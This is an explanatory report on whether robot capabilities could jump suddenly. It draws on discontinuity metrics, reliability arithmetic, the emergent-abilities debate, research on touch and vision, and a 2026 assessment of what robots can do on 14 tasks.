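# Forecasting Sudden Progress in Robotics

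## What would count as a sudden jump in what robots can do?

Forecasting sudden progress in robotics means predicting whether and when robots will become much more capable within a short time. Robots have worked in factories for decades, mostly at tasks that engineers specified beforehand. *Physical AI* (VerWey, 2026), a primer for policymakers from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that analysts and companies now expect a breakthrough comparable to the release of ChatGPT. VerWey is more cautious, noting that robots still do best at the narrow tasks they were designed and trained for, and fail when they have to adapt. Whether that will change suddenly depends partly on what "suddenly" means, and people use the word in several different ways.

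### How a robot senses, decides and acts

According to VerWey, robots share five hardware systems: a structure, actuators (the motors and gears that move it), a power supply, computers and sensors. The mix varies widely. A factory arm costs roughly $20,000 to $150,000 and may have few sensors beyond an encoder at each joint, which measures the joint's position. A wheeled warehouse robot costs $15,000 to $80,000 and carries cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A humanoid costs $50,000 to $500,000 and also needs force sensors in its joints and touch sensors in its hands.

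All of this hardware works in a loop in which the sensors take a reading, a program turns it into commands, the motors carry them out, and the next reading registers the result. Zhang, Shen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory also titled *Physical AI*, use the example of a glass to show why the loop matters. An AI system may correctly explain how to pick up a glass but be unable to estimate its weight, detect that it is starting to slip, or adjust the grip. A correct estimate is also useless if it arrives too late, and the system can't return to a saved state after the glass breaks.

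Navigation means moving the robot's body from place to place, and mostly requires avoiding contact with objects. Manipulation means changing objects through controlled contact, such as by grasping them, moving them or fitting them together. To open a bottle, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, a robot must recognise the bottle, choose a grasp, interpret the resistance of the cap and check that the cap has come off, since it can turn without doing so. The effects of contact can also change abruptly, because a little more force may make an object that was sticking start to slide. Progress in navigation therefore need not bring progress in manipulation. VerWey lists the two as separate weaknesses of humanoids in 2026, which can finish half marathons but struggle to find their own way down a street and cannot do tasks that require dexterity.

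*MANGO* (2026) describes older autonomous systems as having separate modules for perception, planning and control. Learned vision replaces the perception module's hand-written rules with a neural network trained on examples to recognise objects and scenes. Similar training can produce the whole policy, the program that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. Zhang and colleagues note that early learned policies often covered only one skill on one setup, and that a different camera or object could force substantial retraining.

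One answer to that narrowness is a robot foundation model, a policy that developers pretrain on broad data and then adapt to particular robots and tasks. Vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take in images and instructions and output movements, now dominate work on manipulation. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), a review of the field, uses the name only for models that generate control commands directly, which excludes a language model that only picks a skill such as "grasp" from a preset menu.

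At each step a VLA receives camera images, the instruction and often the positions of the robot's joints. It converts the images and words into tokens, the small units that a language model processes, and combines them in a single network. *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) describes the output as a list of numbers that stand for low-level commands such as joint velocities or gripper movements. RT-2, an early model from Google, produces these numbers by dividing each dimension of movement into 256 steps and writing the step numbers as text, while some later models generate continuous values. Modern VLAs usually predict a short run of movements at once, which limits the build-up of errors and makes the motion smoother.

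Many VLAs start from a model already trained on images and text, so they do not have to learn what a towel is from robot demonstrations alone. Zhang and colleagues point out that this earlier training does not supply the experience of contact that an unfamiliar robot lacks. Transfer, meaning success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data, is therefore important. A model may handle new objects only in the old workspace, or interpret a new instruction but lack the motor skill to carry it out. It may also work on a new robot body only after new demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues therefore ask anyone who claims transfer to state what changed and what stayed the same.

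### Measuring a jump in years

Suppose the best robots' success rate at some task has risen by 2 percentage points a year, and one new release raises it by 20 points. That release has made ten years of progress at once. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, measures jumps this way. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence) defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure substantially above what past progress would have led one to expect. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years of past progress that would have produced the same improvement.

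The exact calculation, which AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out, also subtracts the time that really passed:

size of discontinuity = (gain ÷ past gain per year) − years since the last data point

If the release came one year after its predecessor, the discontinuity is nine years, because one year's progress was due anyway. If it came ten years after, with nothing in between, the discontinuity is zero. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) labels jumps of 10 to 100 years "moderate" and those of at least 100 years "large", so the nine-year jump would just miss the cut. (Jumps of more than ten years appear to be rare in the history of technology, on the group's reading.)

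The method needs a trend to compare against. AI Impacts asks for at least two earlier data points, and calls a discontinuity "robust" only if a researcher judges that it clearly departs from an established trend. When the earlier data are scattered or sparse, it should not be surprising if the next point falls off the trend line. The group also excludes the first instance of anything. For example, the first robot to fold a shirt takes the number of shirt-folding robots from zero to one, which counts as infinitely many years of progress, but we learn very little from it.

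A harder problem is that the same release can be a sudden jump by one measure and not by another. Suppose a robot's success rate climbs from 92% to 98% over three years, again at 2 points a year, and a year later a new release reaches 99.8%. The success rate has risen 1.8 points, slightly less than the trend. But the robot used to fail once in 50 attempts and now fails once in 500. Over the previous three years, the number of attempts per failure had risen from 12.5 to 50, doubling every eighteen months. A tenfold rise at that pace would take about five years, so by this measure the release came about four years early. Both measures are valid, although someone who has to deal with the failures will care more about how often they happen.

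### Sudden effects from a smooth trend

People also call progress sudden when it stays on trend. A steady improvement can cross a point at which usefulness changes sharply, or a feedback loop can make the trend steeper. The example of a hotel laundry, in which all figures are invented, illustrates both. Handling laundry is hard for real robots. VerWey notes that industrial robots that handle boxes and car parts well "fail spectacularly" with soft and stretchy objects.

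A worker in the laundry costs $18 an hour and folds 120 towels an hour, so each towel costs 15 cents to fold. A robot costs 10 cents a towel to own and run. Each failure takes a worker 100 seconds to fix, which adds 50 cents. The robot folds 80% of towels correctly today and improves by 2 percentage points a year.

A *technical threshold* is the point at which a robot can do a stated task at a stated success rate under stated conditions. If the laundry sets it at 80% of dry bath towels, fed in one at a time, the robot has already crossed it. An *economic threshold* is the point at which using the robot for a task costs less than the alternative, with failures and supervision counted. At 80%, the robot costs an average of 20 cents a towel (10 cents plus a fifth of 50 cents), while a worker costs 15 cents, so the laundry keeps its workers. The robot's success rate rises by 2 points a year,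 which lowers its cost by one cent a year. After five years, at 90%, it costs the same as a worker, and after six it is a cent cheaper. A visitor would see no robots folding towels for five years and then, quite soon, a room full of them. But because the success rate rose by the same amount every year, the formula gives a discontinuity of zero each time.

AI Impacts illustrates such payoff thresholds with boats, which improve continuously until, one day, they can reach the next island. But the group doubts that value often jumps in this way. If a large reward lies just beyond some level of performance, makers should be willing to spend heavily to reach it, and the buyer ends up with a much better product at a much higher price. The group says that this argument is theoretical and that it does not know how well supported the argument is.

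A simpler reason for doubt is that buyers differ, so a change that is abrupt for one laundry may be gradual for the industry. If the wage in the example were $24 an hour, the robot would break even at 85%, but at $14 it would have to reach about 96%. At 2 points a year, the robot would take more than five years to get from the first level to the second. AI Impacts makes a similar point about competition with people in general, arguing that human skill varies, so there is no single level to overtake.

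With a feedback loop, the maker trains the robot on failures recorded by trial robots, and each year's gain is a quarter larger than the last (2 points, then 2.5, then 3.1). After five years the robot folds 96% of towels instead of 90%, and it breaks even during the fourth year. The yearly gain has more than doubled, but no single release stands out. Even the fifth is only about eight months ahead of where the average pace of the previous four years would have put it. AI Impacts says that a feedback loop is not strictly a discontinuity, since each step is only a little faster than the last, but that it would look much like one if growth became fast enough soon enough.

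Most feedback loops stay below the *self-sustaining threshold*, the point beyond which each round of improvement makes the next round faster. Suppose that each year's gain is only 0.8 times the one before. A first gain of 2 points leads to gains of 1.6 and then 1.28, and the total never exceeds 10 points, no matter how many years pass. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* draws the same contrast for AI that designs better AI, where some systems might "fizzle out" after a few improvements and others keep improving. It compares the threshold to criticality in a nuclear chain reaction.

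Progress in folding towels alone could not stay above this threshold for long, because a success rate cannot exceed 100%. The data or income from laundry work would have to improve robots at other tasks too. VerWey describes a wider loop in which better AI makes robots more useful, better prospects attract investment, investment pays for better hardware, and better hardware collects better data. In theory, VerWey writes, this loop would steadily improve robots while their cost held steady or fell. Some scepticism is warranted because, as AI Impacts observes, positive feedback is common but very rarely goes fast enough and far enough to dominate anything.

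If it did so in robotics, the result might be a *fast takeoff*, meaning growth in robot ability or numbers that goes from ordinary to transformative within months or a few years. "Transformative" means large enough to change the whole economy, which a single profitable laundry robot would not do. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes a fast takeoff from a discontinuity, noting that a smooth growth curve can be steep enough to produce a fast takeoff on its own.

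The essay uses "discontinuous" more broadly than AI Impacts does, to include an abrupt change in the rate of progress. If robots that had gained 2 points a year began to gain 6, that change would be a discontinuity under the essay's definition. By AI Impacts' formula, the first yearly release would be only two years ahead of trend, below the ten-year mark.

### What a forecast has to specify

Forecasts can be compared only if each one states its threshold. Three people who agree on every fact about the hotel laundry, on its original trend of 2 points a year, could still disagree about when robots will fold towels. Someone using the technical threshold would answer "already", and someone using the economic threshold would answer "in about five years". Someone waiting for laundry robots to set off self-sustaining progress may answer "never", because the gains do not grow on that trend.

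It also has to name a success rate. "Robots can fold towels" is a fair description of a robot that succeeds 80% of the time and of one that succeeds 92% of the time, but the first costs five cents more per towel than a worker and the second costs one cent less.

The conditions matter just as much and are easier to leave out. Folding dry towels of one size, fed in one at a time under constant light, is a different task from folding a damp heap of children's clothes in a house that was not in the robot's training data. A forecaster should state which objects and places are new to the robot, whether it receives extra demonstrations first, and how long it must work without help. Zhang and colleagues distinguish the success rate, the share of trials that meet a stated criterion, from reliability, the delivery of specified results over a stated period. A robot that folds nine towels out of ten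 while an engineer resets the table after each one has shown a high success rate, but not the reliability a laundry manager would need to leave it unattended.

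## Does better robot vision set off rapid gains in other abilities?

In *Is a Cambrian Explosion Coming for Robotics?*, published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Gill Pratt (2015) suggested that learned vision might start a feedback loop in robotics. Pratt had until recently run the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US military contest in which robots had to turn valves, climb stairs and drive a car. His paper gives a clear version of the view that one new ability can make many others possible.

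### Pratt's argument

Roughly half a billion years ago, animals diversified very quickly in the Cambrian explosion. One theory is that the evolution of vision set it off, because animals that could see were much better at hunting and finding mates. Pratt noticed that robots were acquiring vision too. Deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on very large sets of examples, had recently made computers much better at recognising objects in images.

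Pratt listed eight technical trends that favoured robots. Five concern computing and communications: faster processors, better wireless links, a larger internet, more data storage and more computing power worldwide. The other three are better tools for designing and machining parts, better energy storage, and electronics that waste less power. None of the eight is specifically an advance in robot hands or touch sensing.

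Pratt argued that combining deep learning with cloud robotics, a term the roboticist James Kuffner coined in 2010, could lead to a "virtuous cycle of explosive growth". An article in Communications of the ACM explains that cloud robotics moves robots' memory and processing to remote computers, because learning takes more of both than a robot can easily carry. The connected robots can then pool what they learn. In Pratt's cycle, a larger fleet gathers more experience, which makes every robot more competent, and more competent robots presumably attract more buyers.

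The blog post *A Robot Cambrian Explosion* also quotes Pratt's comparison of how fast people and robots can share what they know. People communicate at about 10 bits a second, while robots can exceed a gigabit a second, which is roughly 100 million times faster. People also spend decades learning before they add much to common knowledge, whereas a new robot could start with everything the other robots know and contribute almost at once.

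Pratt acknowledged that one large problem was unsolved. He called it "generalizable knowledge representation", meaning a way to store what a robot learns so that it applies in other situations. For example, a memory of grasping one mug has to help the robot grasp a different mug, and ideally a jug. Pratt gave no date for a solution and wrote that "the timing of tipping points is hard to predict", as quoted in Discover Magazine's *What a Robot Cambrian Explosion Means*. By April 2026 he sounded more willing to commit himself. According to an IEEE Spectrum headline reproduced in *The architect of the DARPA Robotics Challenge On Humanoids* (2026), he declared that the moment for humanoid robots "is finally here".

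The argument depends on four premises:

1. Vision triggered the Cambrian explosion.
2. Poor perception was what held robots back.
3. Once robots can see well, their other abilities improve quickly.
4. Sharing experience makes these gains compound.

Pratt could be right about robots even if his claim about Cambrian animals is wrong, so that claim matters least, though it gives the argument much of its appeal.

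### Eyes and the Cambrian explosion

The zoologist Andrew Parker set out the theory in his 2003 book *In the Blink of an Eye*. He argues that before eyes evolved, animals hunted and escaped at close range, using smell, vibration and touch. Once predators could see their prey from a distance, the prey needed armour, spines and new ways to flee. Parker argues that this arms race produced many of the new body forms in the fossil record.

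Many scientists doubt that the evolution of vision set off the Cambrian explosion. Eyes may have evolved long before the Cambrian period, in which case they would not explain the explosion's timing. Smell and pressure sensing work over longer distances than sight in the sea, yet their evolution apparently set off nothing comparable.

Even if Parker is right, the Cambrian analogy gives us little reason to expect an explosion in robotics or to rule one out. The first animals with good eyes already had muscles, a sense of touch and nerves to coordinate them, so vision improved a body that already worked. Robots have acquired their senses in the opposite order, and most can see far better than they can feel. The Cambrian explosion was also mainly an increase in variety, while Pratt's mechanism would make robots more competent and more numerous.

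### What happened after computers learned to see

Learned vision is a good test of Pratt's argument because its breakthrough can be dated. ImageNet was an annual contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. An answer counted as an error if the right label was not among the program's five best guesses. The winner's error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, of the University of Toronto, won with a deep neural network that had an error rate of 15.3%. The runner-up had an error rate of 26.2%, no better than the previous year's winner.

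By AI Impacts' formula, this famous jump is fairly small. The error rate fell by 2.4 points in 2011 and by 10.5 points in 2012, which is about 4.4 years of progress at the 2011 rate. Subtracting the year that had passed leaves a discontinuity of about 3.4 years, well short of the ten-year mark. This figure is rough because the trend is based on only two earlier contests. But the change of method has lasted. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several industrial robots, writes in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) that deep learning has been the dominant way to interpret images since 2012.

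If poor perception had been the main thing holding robots back, manipulation should have improved quickly after 2012, but the hardware, at least, barely changed. Engineers developed the parallel-jaw gripper, which has two fingers that move together and apart, in the mid-1960s, and Brooks says it is still the dominant robot hand. The only difference he finds between one he used at Stanford in the 1970s and one his company sold in the 2010s is that the newer gripper has a camera in it. He also says no one has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work.

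Better vision accounts for only part of the great improvement in robot walking. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026), humanoids in 2015 fell constantly. Engineers have since used trial and error in simulation to train neural networks that control the whole body. They also replaced heavy hydraulics with springy electric motors that absorb unexpected impacts. Sangbae Kim of MIT, who pioneered these motors, told the magazine that the learning method solved much of the problem, "but the hardware was the enabler". Still, Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics answered "Not reliably" when the magazine asked whether the company's humanoid, Digit, could handle any set of stairs or any doorway.

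Vision may still have been important, as one of several things that robots lacked. In an invented example, a robot finds the object 50% of the time, chooses a sensible plan 90% of the time and grasps successfully 60% of the time. It completes the task in 27% of attempts, because the three rates multiply. If better vision raises the first rate to 99%, the robot completes the task in 53% of attempts, nearly double the original rate. Perfect vision would add less than one percentage point more, so any larger gain would have to come from better planning or grasping.

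### Where seeing was enough

Vision is most useful in work where contact is simple or where the robot should avoid it altogether. Brooks reports that suction cups have become common in warehouses for handling cases and packages. The camera only has to find a suitable patch of surface, and air pressure holds the package, so the robot doesn't need a clever grasp. Packaging has also changed to suit the robots, with soft parcels and suction cups developing together.

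Driving is the other large success. A car needs to know what is around it and where everything is going, and touching any of it is a failure. Brooks, who is very sceptical about humanoids, writes that people have come to expect human-level city driving from robotaxis. (Many of these cars carry lidar as well, so cameras do not deserve all the credit.)

Robots trained on demonstrations can fold towels, and Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson on why. The task needs little force at the wrist, the hand only has to open and close, and an accuracy of 1 to 3 centimetres is enough. The robot can also see whether it has hold of the towel. Vision substitutes for touch here, which is one reason not to treat a good laundry demonstration as evidence of general dexterity.

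Learned vision entered robotics a second time through models trained on images and text from the web. Google DeepMind introduced vision-language-action models in 2023 with RT-2. Carolina Parada, the company's head of robotics, gave Quanta Magazine the example of a person who says "I'm thirsty". A robot with such a model can work out that the person probably wants a drink and generate the steps for fetching one. Programmers previously had to write those steps by hand.

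This is evidence for Pratt, because better recognition made robots more useful without anyone teaching them each object. But RT-2's developers reported that the web data gave the robot no new movements. It could use the movements in its robot data in more situations, such as picking up an object it had never seen in a demonstration. It would not learn to unscrew a cap from pictures of bottles alone.

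### Where robots fail now

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 sort robot failures by cause. On short tasks, they mostly find that robots fail when they try to grasp an object. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) tests learned policies on a low-cost arm and separates semantic failures, such as misunderstanding the scene, from execution failures. Its execution score averages how often the grasp was unstable and how often the robot got stuck repeating a movement. Execution failures were high for every policy, while semantic failures varied, so better scene understanding evidently did not bring a reliable grip. For example, the policy Wall-X made fewer semantic errors than SmolVLA, but execution problems still dominated its failures.

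*Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) reports a similar pattern on real robots. Its system picks out the requested object from the clutter and passes the result to the policy. When the robot failed, the system had usually found the right object, but the gripper held it badly or bumped into it. Less often, the system picked out the wrong object, as when a mayonnaise bottle hid the mustard. The developers built this system specifically to improve perception, so perceptual mistakes may well account for a larger share of other robots' failures.

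*Failing Forward* (2026) examines 150 failed episodes, which contained 424 separate attempts. Most of the attempts were failed grasps. In 22.6% of the attempts, however, the robot did not try anything, and a better camera or fingertip would not obviously fix that.

A count of failed grasps doesn't show whether a robot needs better vision or a better sense of touch. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) traces bad grasps of small features, such as a zipper tab, mostly to errors of less than a centimetre or to a wrist at the wrong angle. These could be failures of contact, since the fingers miss, or of perception, since the robot may have misjudged where the tab was. Either a camera closer to the fingers or a fingertip that could feel the tab might fix them.

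Other problems appear when robots have to do more than pick something up. For *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026), eight robotics experts watched 500 recordings of a policy, ten for each of 50 tasks, and sorted the failures into ten categories. In some failures the robot handled objects poorly, but in others it mixed up two tasks, stopped halfway or failed to position itself.

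### Does dexterity depend on touch?

Brooks thinks that robots are missing a sense of touch, and that more video will not make up for it. He starts from the three great successes of learning from raw data: speech recognition, image labelling and language models. In each case, he says, the data were less raw than they seem. Engineers cut speech into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split it into frequency bands before a network learns from it. Image networks have a structure, modelled on the brains of cats and monkeys, that lets them recognise an object anywhere in the picture. These techniques grew out of long experience with recording sounds and images for people to hear and see later. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and play back touch.

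This contradicts one of Pratt's reasons for optimism, which was that deep learning would spread from task to task because it uses general techniques with little subject-specific structure. Brooks replies that deep learning had such structure all along. He may be overstating this for images, since many newer networks have much less of it and do as well when trained on enough pictures. But even a completely general method needs data, and there is very little for touch.

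People depend on touch. Brooks cites research that found about 17,000 touch receptors in the hairless skin of a human hand, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. He also describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, her fingertips are anaesthetised, and she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long, but she still lights the match. She could still see it and feel forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand. The videos show that fingertip sensation makes a person much faster, but not that dexterity is impossible without it.

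Brooks concludes that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away. Scientific American contrasts this with a March 2025 remark by Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who called the gap a "few-years-away problem". Both men have a commercial interest in the question, since Nvidia supplies computing for AI and Brooks's company makes wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investment.

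Remotely operated robots provide the best reply to Brooks. Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, told Quanta Magazine that today's hardware is "incredibly capable" when a person controls it. Operators usually get little or no touch feedback from the robot. If they can do a task by watching, the cameras and grippers must be good enough for that task, and the robot needs a better policy. Parada says her team has been surprised by how far robots can get by learning to move between positions, without any other sensing.

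Some evidence also suggests that simple hands can do delicate work. Holson proposed a "humanoid Olympics" of household tasks, which Brooks cites to show how much robots still can't do. In one task, a robot must hang up a dress shirt that starts with one sleeve inside out. A robotics newsletter, *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, has since reported that Physical Intelligence (Pi) won. The company's robots mostly use cameras and two-fingered grippers. This counts against the strongest reading of Brooks but doesn't settle the matter, because a robot can win a contest without being able to repeat the task all day.

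Robots can also compensate for poor control of force by moving slowly. Pulkit Agrawal of MIT compares this to pushing a chair with a car, which is possible if the driver goes slowly enough. But a workaround like this may get a robot past a technical threshold and still leave it far from the economic one, because slower work costs more. In the hotel laundry, a robot that took four times as long over each towel would cost about 40 cents a towel to own and run, instead of 10, and no improvement in its success rate could make it cheaper than a worker.

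Most people who build these robots expect to need force sensing eventually. Scott Kuindersma, formerly of Boston Dynamics, says it would be an overstatement to call force control necessary for every useful task, but that no useful, autonomous humanoid will manage with position control alone. Some of this sensing may be cheap, because newer electric motors can double as force sensors. Brooks himself points to a device from Agrawal's group that fixes a robot hand to a glove. The wearer moves the robot's fingers and feels some of the forces on its joints, while touch sensors in the robot hand record the contact. If this kind of data turns out to be what robots were missing, dexterity could still improve suddenly, but because of touch rather than vision.

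### When does sharing make gains compound?

Pratt's cycle also requires robots to learn from one another, and this part of his argument has held up fairly well. Google's *How Robots Can Acquire New Skills from Their Shared Experience* (2016) describes robots that pool their successes and failures to speed up trial-and-error learning. But a fast connection does not guarantee that the pooled experience is useful. A reader commenting on *A Robot Cambrian Explosion* asks how a robot will know what didn't work unless a human tells it. A camera can easily detect a dropped glass but may miss a screw that has gone in slightly crooked. Robots also cannot share data they never recorded, and Kuindersma notes that videos and human demonstrations lack many of the signals a robot needs to control force intelligently.

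Sharing experience can be useful without its gains compounding. Suppose that a robot's failures halve each time the pool of experience grows tenfold (another invented figure). If 1,000 robots that used to learn alone begin to share, each has 1,000 times as much experience to learn from, and its failures fall to an eighth. That is a large gain, but it comes only once, from connecting the robots. Each further halving requires ten times as much experience. For each halving to arrive sooner than the last, the fleet would have to grow more than tenfold every time. If the fleet only doubled, the next halving would take five times as long as the previous one.

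## How reliable must a robot be to be useful, and how reliable are robots now?

Halving a robot's failures can make a useless robot useful or make no noticeable difference, depending mostly on how many actions it must get right in a row. Clearing a dinner table, for example, might take 50 actions, because the robot has to grasp, carry and put down every plate, glass and fork. If each of n actions succeeds independently with probability p, the robot completes the task with probability pⁿ.

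| Success rate per action | Success rate over 10 actions | Success rate over 50 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

Robots that succeed 90% and 95% of the time on each step would seem almost equally useless to someone who wants the whole table cleared. A robot that succeeds 99% of the time on each step would clear it three evenings out of five.

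Steady improvement can therefore look sudden. Suppose that a robot starts with a 90% success rate per action and halves its failure rate every year. Over the next five years, its success rate on the whole table rises from 0.5% to 8%, 28%, 53%, 73% and 86%. The owner would notice little change in the first year and a great deal in the next two. By AI Impacts' formula, however, even the rise from 8% to 28% is only about two years ahead of the trend, and the failure rate per action stays on its own trend throughout.

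In practice the actions affect one another, so pⁿ is only a rough guide. It can be too low if failures cluster. A robot that works perfectly in 99 kitchens out of 100 and fails at everything in the last one averages 99% per action, but it clears 99% of tables, not 61%. Errors can also carry over, as when a plate placed crookedly in the rack leaves no room for the next. Multiplying success rates from separate tests of each action then gives too high an answer.

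The ability to recover from failures matters even more. A robot that succeeds at 95% of its actions will complete a 50-action task 8% of the time. If it can retry every failed action once, it succeeds at 99.75% of actions and completes the task 88% of the time. But it can't retry after breaking a glass, and it won't retry after a failure it doesn't detect. If only half of its failures allow a second attempt, it completes the task 26% of the time.

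Tests of real systems show the same steep decline as tasks get longer. Nvidia and INSAIT, a Bulgarian research institute, built a test called LADDER that varies the number of consecutive actions. Fakti.bg's *Technology giant NVIDIA and Bulgarian INSAIT have created a new platform* reports that the best models succeed only about a third of the time when a task needs eight to ten actions. If the actions were independent, that would mean each one succeeds 87% to 90% of the time. One leading model developed specifically for robots can move a single object but almost never completes five or more actions in a row.

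### Is the jump only in the scoring?

Language model researchers have debated similar arithmetic. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that the jump in ability often comes from how researchers score the answers.

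Their example is arithmetic. Suppose that a model has to produce a five-digit answer and gets a point only if every digit is right. If its success rate per digit rises from 50% to 90%, its score rises from 3% to 59%. The average number of wrong digits, meanwhile, falls from 2.5 to 0.5, in direct proportion to the error rate. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the same answers from OpenAI's GPT-3 family by counting errors, the sharp jumps became smooth curves. They also wrote more test questions, and found that small models which had seemed unable to do the sums at all were in fact doing better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. (The formula assumes that the digits are independent, which they admit in a footnote is false.)

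*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported jumps but not all of them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tried continuous scores on two exam-style tests and still found a tipping point. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in their random starting point, and the models' results fell into separate clusters even on a continuous score.

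A practical reply is also that users often need the whole task done. A robot that gets a key almost into the lock still hasn't opened the door. For such tasks, all-or-nothing scoring measures what the buyer wants, and the sudden rise in usefulness is real even if the robot's underlying skill improved smoothly. Partial success is still useful in other jobs. If a robot folds 45 out of 50 towels, a person can fold the rest.

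The argument of Schaeffer and colleagues is still useful to forecasters. By tracking failures per action, they can predict a sharp rise in the success rate years ahead, whereas tracking only how often the robot clears the table gives them almost no warning.

### When does a robot pay for itself?

A success rate alone cannot settle whether a robot is worth using. The economic threshold also depends on its speed, what a failure costs and how much supervision it needs:

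cost per task = (robot cost per hour + supervision cost per hour) ÷ tasks per hour + failure rate × cost of a failure

Suppose a robot in a hotel laundry costs $6 an hour and folds 60 towels an hour. Before failures, it costs 10 cents a towel, which saves 5 cents compared with a worker at 15 cents a towel. The highest failure rate a buyer can tolerate is the saving per task divided by the cost of a failure. If each failure costs 50 cents, that is 5 cents divided by 50 cents, or one towel in ten.

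That calculation leaves out the cost of supervising the robot. If one worker on $18 an hour watches ten robots, supervision adds 3 cents a towel, which cuts the saving to 2 cents and raises the required success rate from 90% to 96%. With six robots per worker, supervision uses up the whole saving, so even a robot that never failed would break even.

A robot also needs to be more reliable when its mistakes are more expensive. Without supervision, it needs a success rate of 99% if each failure ruins a $5 towel, and 99.9% if each failure does $50 of damage. If the robot folded only 40 towels an hour, even a perfect success rate would just bring it level with the worker.

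A software change can cut these costs quickly. In an experiment by Robocurve, a startup that builds robot benchmarks, OpenAI's Astra model had to stand three bottles upright using real robotic arms. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that it succeeded in 5 out of 10 attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes and an average AI processing cost of $164.34 per attempt. Robocurve then changed the control tools so that Astra could adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once. The same model succeeded in 10 out of 10 attempts, with a median time of 4 minutes and an average cost of $12.72. The processing cost per success fell from about $329 to about $13. Ten attempts is a small sample, and $13 is still very expensive for standing up three bottles.

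The robot's body can fail as well. Understanding AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes an analyst's estimate that Unitree's G1, one of the most common humanoids, can work for 5 to 15 minutes before it needs 10 minutes to cool down. It is therefore idle 40% to 67% of the time, which greatly raises its cost per hour of work. According to the newsletter, a robot's purchase price has historically been well under half the total cost of deploying it. Agility Robotics found that a few of its robots fell over when they crouched, because a flexing circuit board had gradually worked a cable loose. The fault appeared only after thousands of steps, so a test of 100 attempts would probably miss it. A long enough test of mean time between failures, the average operating time before a robot fails or needs help, would include it.

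### What robots could do in February 2026

In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, assessed robots on 14 tasks from industry, the home and navigation. For each task, they reviewed the evidence on success rate, speed, cost and transfer, and assigned one of five grades based on whichever robot did best, whatever its shape. They excluded robots that follow a script or a remote operator. The assessment relies on published demonstrations, deployments and interviews, so many of the figures come from the robots' makers.

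| Grade | Meaning | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown individual skills, with severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting keys and other small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Validated in lab | Robots have shown most of the required abilities in controlled settings, with reasonable reliability | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
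| Pilot deployment | Robots do real work within a limited area or role | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | Robots do the work commercially, with proven economic value | Picking varied items in warehouses; navigating underwater |

Warehouse picking is the only manipulation task in the top grade. Amazon's Vulcan arm handles items from books to bags of sweets at close to human speed, and calls a person when it can't pick something up. Based on interviews with roboticists, Rivière and Denain estimate that robots in such warehouses succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%.

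Package sorting was less advanced. In an hour of unedited video, a humanoid made by Figure sorted packages with about 95% success, but at roughly a quarter of an average worker's speed. If that worker earned $18 an hour, the robot would have to cost less than $4.50 an hour to compete, even before accounting for its mistakes.

Inserting a key is a much harder test of precision. Physical Intelligence showed a robot unlocking a lockbox and a door, taking about five times as long as a person. The task was part of Holson's "humanoid Olympics", in which the company's robots averaged about 52% success. Holson says in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that he had expected key insertion to require force sensing, but the company's robots managed without it. However, the robots used the same locks throughout, and Rivière and Denain suspect that the company had trained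 them on those locks.

The best demonstration in furniture assembly was of a robot at Berkeley that holds planks in position while a person drives every screw. It works with one type of plank, and the last plank has special handles to make it easier to grip.

Results in the home vary with the chore. Physical Intelligence reports 95% success at folding T-shirts and shorts, but 75% on harder items such as jeans. A DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in a 24-hour run, with 99.4% success and no human help. The company's robots also folded over 200,000 towels for commercial clients in three months, and 99% of them were accepted. That rate is high enough for the hypothetical hotel laundry, but family laundry is less uniform than towels.

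No robot had cleaned a whole kitchen, although several could do parts of the job, such as loading large dishes into a dishwasher. Robots had grilled meat and made sandwiches, but none had attempted a full pasta recipe. Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that robots fail about 88% of household tasks on average. This figure depends heavily on which chores the testers include.

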